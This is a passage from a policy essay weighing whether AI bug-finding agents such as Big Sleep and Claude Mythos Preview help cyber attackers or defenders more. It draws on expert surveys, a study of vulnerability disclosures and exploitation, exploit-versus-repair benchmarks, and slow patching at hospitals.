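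Trail of Bits did this work in partnership with OpenAI and withheld the details until zlib's maintainers could fix the bugs, so outsiders could not check the claims at the time. But if the account is right, the choice between an agent and a target-specific fuzzer is becoming less meaningful. Most projects never had such a fuzzer, mainly because of the labor that the 2024 comparison left out, and an agent can now do much of that labor.

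## What the claim adds to the dispute over attack and defense

People who study computer security disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. They call this a question about the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy attack is compared with defense, given the technology both sides have. But the phrase covers at least three questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones:

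- Who finds bugs first?
- Once someone has found a bug, do defenders fix it faster than attackers learn to exploit it?
- Who suffers the harm?

Even if a vendor finds a bug before attackers do, its users may remain exposed. The vendor could fix the bug within a day, but a hospital that takes a year to install updates could still lose its patient records.

The Big Sleep post is mainly about finding bugs. The team's remarks on cheaper triage are relevant to how quickly bugs get fixed. The post's argument implies nothing about harm except that a bug caught before release hurts nobody.

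Some participants in the dispute cite the post, but only as an example of a successful find. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists it among cases of AI finding memory-safety bugs. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) mentions the SQLite bug as early evidence that agents can help. Neither paper discusses the idea of an asymmetric advantage. The claim that Glazunov and his teammates published is relevant to the dispute, but there's no sign that it changed anyone's position.

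### What the experts expect

Guo and colleagues asked AI and security experts to rate the balance on a scale from 0, where only attackers benefit from AI, to 100, where only defenders do. The average answer was 34 for two years ahead, 44 for five years and 50 for ten. On average, the experts expected attackers to benefit more at first and the gap to close by the tenth year.

The standard deviation around that 50 was 26 points, so many of them must have expected one side to be well ahead rather than parity. Even for the next two years, about 29% thought AI would favor defenders.

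Pessimists most often argued that attackers need only one bug, while defenders have to secure everything. This is also the weak point in the Big Sleep team's argument. Respondents added that defenders take longer to trust new tools because a failed defense has far worse consequences than a failed attack. Optimists cited defenders' larger budgets, better data and early access to new models.

The survey question was much broader than the team's claim, though. It covered phishing and deepfakes, and the experts rated AI as more useful for attacking people than for attacking computer systems. Someone could believe that AI will help SQLite's developers more than its attackers and still answer 30.

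*AI and the Future of National Security*, a newer survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, collected answers from 111 national security experts between April and July 2026. It found that 57% expected AI to favor attackers in the near term. Yet 81% said that all defensive capabilities were very likely to improve, and 92% thought that AI agents could already discover vulnerabilities on their own. Most respondents therefore accepted the premise that the Big Sleep team was trying to establish in 2024. They worried more about the speed and volume of attacks, and about how little skill an attacker would need.

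The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review for US policymakers, gives a reason for this pattern. AI can reduce the steps and time needed for much of an attacker's work. Checking alerts, coordinating a response and rolling out patches are harder to speed up, because they involve many teams and a mistake can break something important. According to the review, attackers are likely to benefit in the near term, but defenders could gain the advantage later with sustained investment.

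Sources disagree about whether attackers start with the advantage. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found that AI had historically benefited defenders, but warned that future models could change this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leave the matter open and think the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. For example, defenders in critical sectors can't easily adopt AI tools without a standard way to check the tools' quality, and attackers don't need one.

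Most of this is compatible with the Big Sleep post. The team called its work a promising path but did not say how long it would take, so someone who expects five bad years can still agree with everything in the post. The disagreement is over whether better bug-finding is enough if repair stays slow.

### More bugs found, but about as many attacks

The best evidence on finding bugs comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was much better at finding and exploiting bugs than any publicly available model. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from using any of its models, so they could not join.

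Mosk used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing the growth in disclosed vulnerabilities at 13 firms with access and 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Firms with access gained roughly 36 more disclosures per firm per month than the Chinese firms did, an increase of about 120% on a base of 29. Disclosures of high-impact bugs grew to about two and a half times their earlier level. Before the launch, the firms' own staff found about 4 of the disclosed bugs per firm each month, and afterward they found 32.

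This is strong evidence that AI helps defenders find bugs, including serious ones. The size of the effect is less certain because the two groups are very different. The average Chinese firm in the sample disclosed less than one vulnerability a month, and much of the group's total came from makers of cheap routers. When Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms as the comparison group, the estimate fell to about 40%. That comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic let more organizations in, so it may miss much of the effect.

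Finding more bugs is useful only if attackers would otherwise have found and used some of them. To test this, Mosk checked the disclosed bugs against two catalogs of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms' share.

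That is not a clear win for defenders, because the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 newly disclosed vulnerabilities a month across the 13 firms, counting those exploited within three months of disclosure. If attackers use two of the 100 bugs a vendor discloses, and later two of 200, the share exploited has halved but the attackers have lost nothing.

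Mosk's abstract says that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is true but easy to misread, since attackers might never have found those flaws. The body of the paper is more careful, attributing the lower share to dilution, calling the decline suggestive rather than established, and saying the data do not yet show that defenders are reaching the bugs that matter before attackers do.

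There may still be a benefit, but it would take time to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of the exploits they used between April and September before the launch. The firms also have only about four zero-days a month between them, and Mosk's counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

The study also bears on the objection that attackers will move to software that no defender is searching. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers, who had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had specialized in the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer bugs there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. So when a big vendor starts using AI, some human defenders move to neglected code too. But the effect is small. For researchers who had done most of their work on the 13 firms' code, it comes to about one fewer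 bug there every two years, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

### Repair as the bottleneck

Many people in the field now think that finding bugs is the easy part and that the main constraint is developers' capacity to fix them. Mosk's results on this are mixed. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys bug reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, records how long each fix takes. The firms with access did not get slower at fixing these bugs, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users.

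But those figures cover only bugs that somebody fixed. Mosk cites a report by Anthropic that its partners found over 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in only a month, most of them still undisclosed. The extra disclosures in Mosk's data come to roughly 470 a month, and at that rate disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is crude, since the partners were also searching open-source software and the 470 include less serious bugs, but it suggests that a large backlog of undisclosed bugs was building up.

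A more direct test is to have the same AI system exploit a bug in one run and repair it in another. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) did this with 209 publicly known memory-safety bugs in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the known exploit's effects, and a repair did if the patched program built and no longer showed those effects.

| Agent software and model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
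|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

In the two rows for OpenCode, the agent managed 40 more attacks with the newer GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.3-Codex, but only three more repairs. The older model's small lead in repair is within the margin of error, and this is a single pair of models. Still, the result is some evidence against the assumption that each new model will help attackers and defenders equally.

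Glazunov and Brand warned in 2024 that weak tests can hide what models can do. Tests that use public bugs can instead make models look more capable than they are, because a model may have seen the published exploit or fix during training. Heldt and colleagues therefore built five more environments whose solutions were not public, including some real vulnerabilities that nobody had patched yet. Across seven AI systems, the average repair score was higher than the average attack score in two environments (0.50 against 0.33, and 0.38 against 0.32). It was lower in the other three, and repairs earned no credit in two of those.

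These scores are hard to compare because an exploit has to work once, whereas a repair has to stop the attack and leave the program's normal functions intact. But that difference fairly reflects the two jobs. In attack-and-defense contests between AI agents in 2025, the defenders' lead disappeared once they also had to keep their service running.

Heldt and colleagues then let the attacker read the defender's patch and try again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but this overstates how often it got around a working patch, because it also won if the patch failed to build or broke the program. In a separate set of tests that is easier to interpret, a different exploit succeeded in 92 of the 524 cases where the original had stopped working, though some of those 524 were unfinished repairs.

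So AI working alone is often worse at repairing software than at attacking it. The results are weaker evidence about cases where people review or write the fix, as at Chrome and SQLite.

Diagnosis was further along than many experts realized. Guo and colleagues asked experts when AI would be able to do nine defensive tasks by itself, and the respondents put fully automatic root-cause analysis of all vulnerabilities last, between three and ten years away. The Big Sleep agent had already produced a nearly finished analysis of one bug. That is far from analyzing all vulnerabilities, but the team was probably right that this part of a defender's work would take less effort early on.

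Attackers are getting faster too. In November 2026, Riley reported Google's finding that an AI framework had turned security patches into exploits. This is evidence about how quickly attackers can exploit a bug after its fix becomes public. It does not show that they find new bugs before defenders do.

### Organizations that patch slowly

None of the results so far show who suffers the harm. Mosk could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them. Guo and colleagues cite an average delay of 471 days between the two for hospital systems. They also found no research on using AI to deploy fixes, as opposed to writing them.

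Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit and now need one. A company that installs updates after a week used to be safe and is now exposed for six days. A hospital that takes 471 days was exposed for 441 days and is now exposed for 470. Faster exploitation therefore makes the biggest difference to organizations that patch fairly quickly. The slowest organizations were already exposed, and for them the change is in how many bugs have exploits and how many people can use them.

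This makes the timing of a discovery matter more than the Big Sleep team suggested. If a defender catches a bug before release, the hospital is as safe as the company because neither has to install a fix. But the fix for a bug that shipped ten years ago protects only those who install it, and it gives attackers a hint about how to attack everyone else. A wave of AI discoveries in old code could therefore make the best-run organizations safer while putting the worst-run ones in more danger.

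There's no sign of this yet in Mosk's data, since attackers exploited no more vulnerabilities than before. But researchers did publish more working exploit code, and the increase relative to the other large non-Chinese firms was roughly in proportion to the extra disclosures. Anyone can use that code against an unpatched system. Mosk's exploitation counts stop three months after disclosure, when a hospital with a 471-day delay would still be exposed for more than a year.

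AI could also help these organizations directly. One respondent to Guo and colleagues argued that most attacks target basic weaknesses and that AI can automate the routine work of fixing them, such as installing known patches and correcting bad settings. If so, the biggest gains for a hospital may come from tools quite unlike Big Sleep.

### Sharing knowledge or giving defenders a head start

The Big Sleep team wanted to keep the public state of the art close to the private one, which fits Project Zero's founding belief that openness helps defenders more than attackers. Project Glasswing is based on nearly the opposite idea, that trusted defenders should get the strongest tools first.

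The case for giving defenders a head start is strongest for bugs in software that has already shipped, because attackers can look for them too. A better model could let defenders find some of these bugs first, which is why Guo and colleagues recommend early access for defenders.

Such a head start will probably be short. The National Academies think controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last. According to Mosk, the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models performed on cyber tasks about as well as US models released four to seven months earlier. If attackers can get comparable models after a similar delay, they will have them well before defenders can clear a 21-month backlog.

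Restricting access also shuts out many defenders. In Mosk's data, individual researchers with no stated employer found more than half of the vulnerabilities disclosed since 2024. The outside researchers who hunt for bugs in big vendors' products did not get Mythos Preview. Whole countries can be shut out too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while its own defenders can't get equivalent tools because of price, infrastructure or another state's export controls.

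The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because publishing a method is different from releasing a model. Google described how Big Sleep found the SQLite bug without disclosing the agent's architecture.

Openness also poses less risk to defenders when developers search their code before release, which is the situation the Big Sleep team had in mind. The priority then is for as many developers as possible to have the tools and use them, including the volunteers who maintain small open-source projects. The case for giving defenders access first is stronger for old bugs, because attackers who learn a new method can use it at once on software that people are already running.
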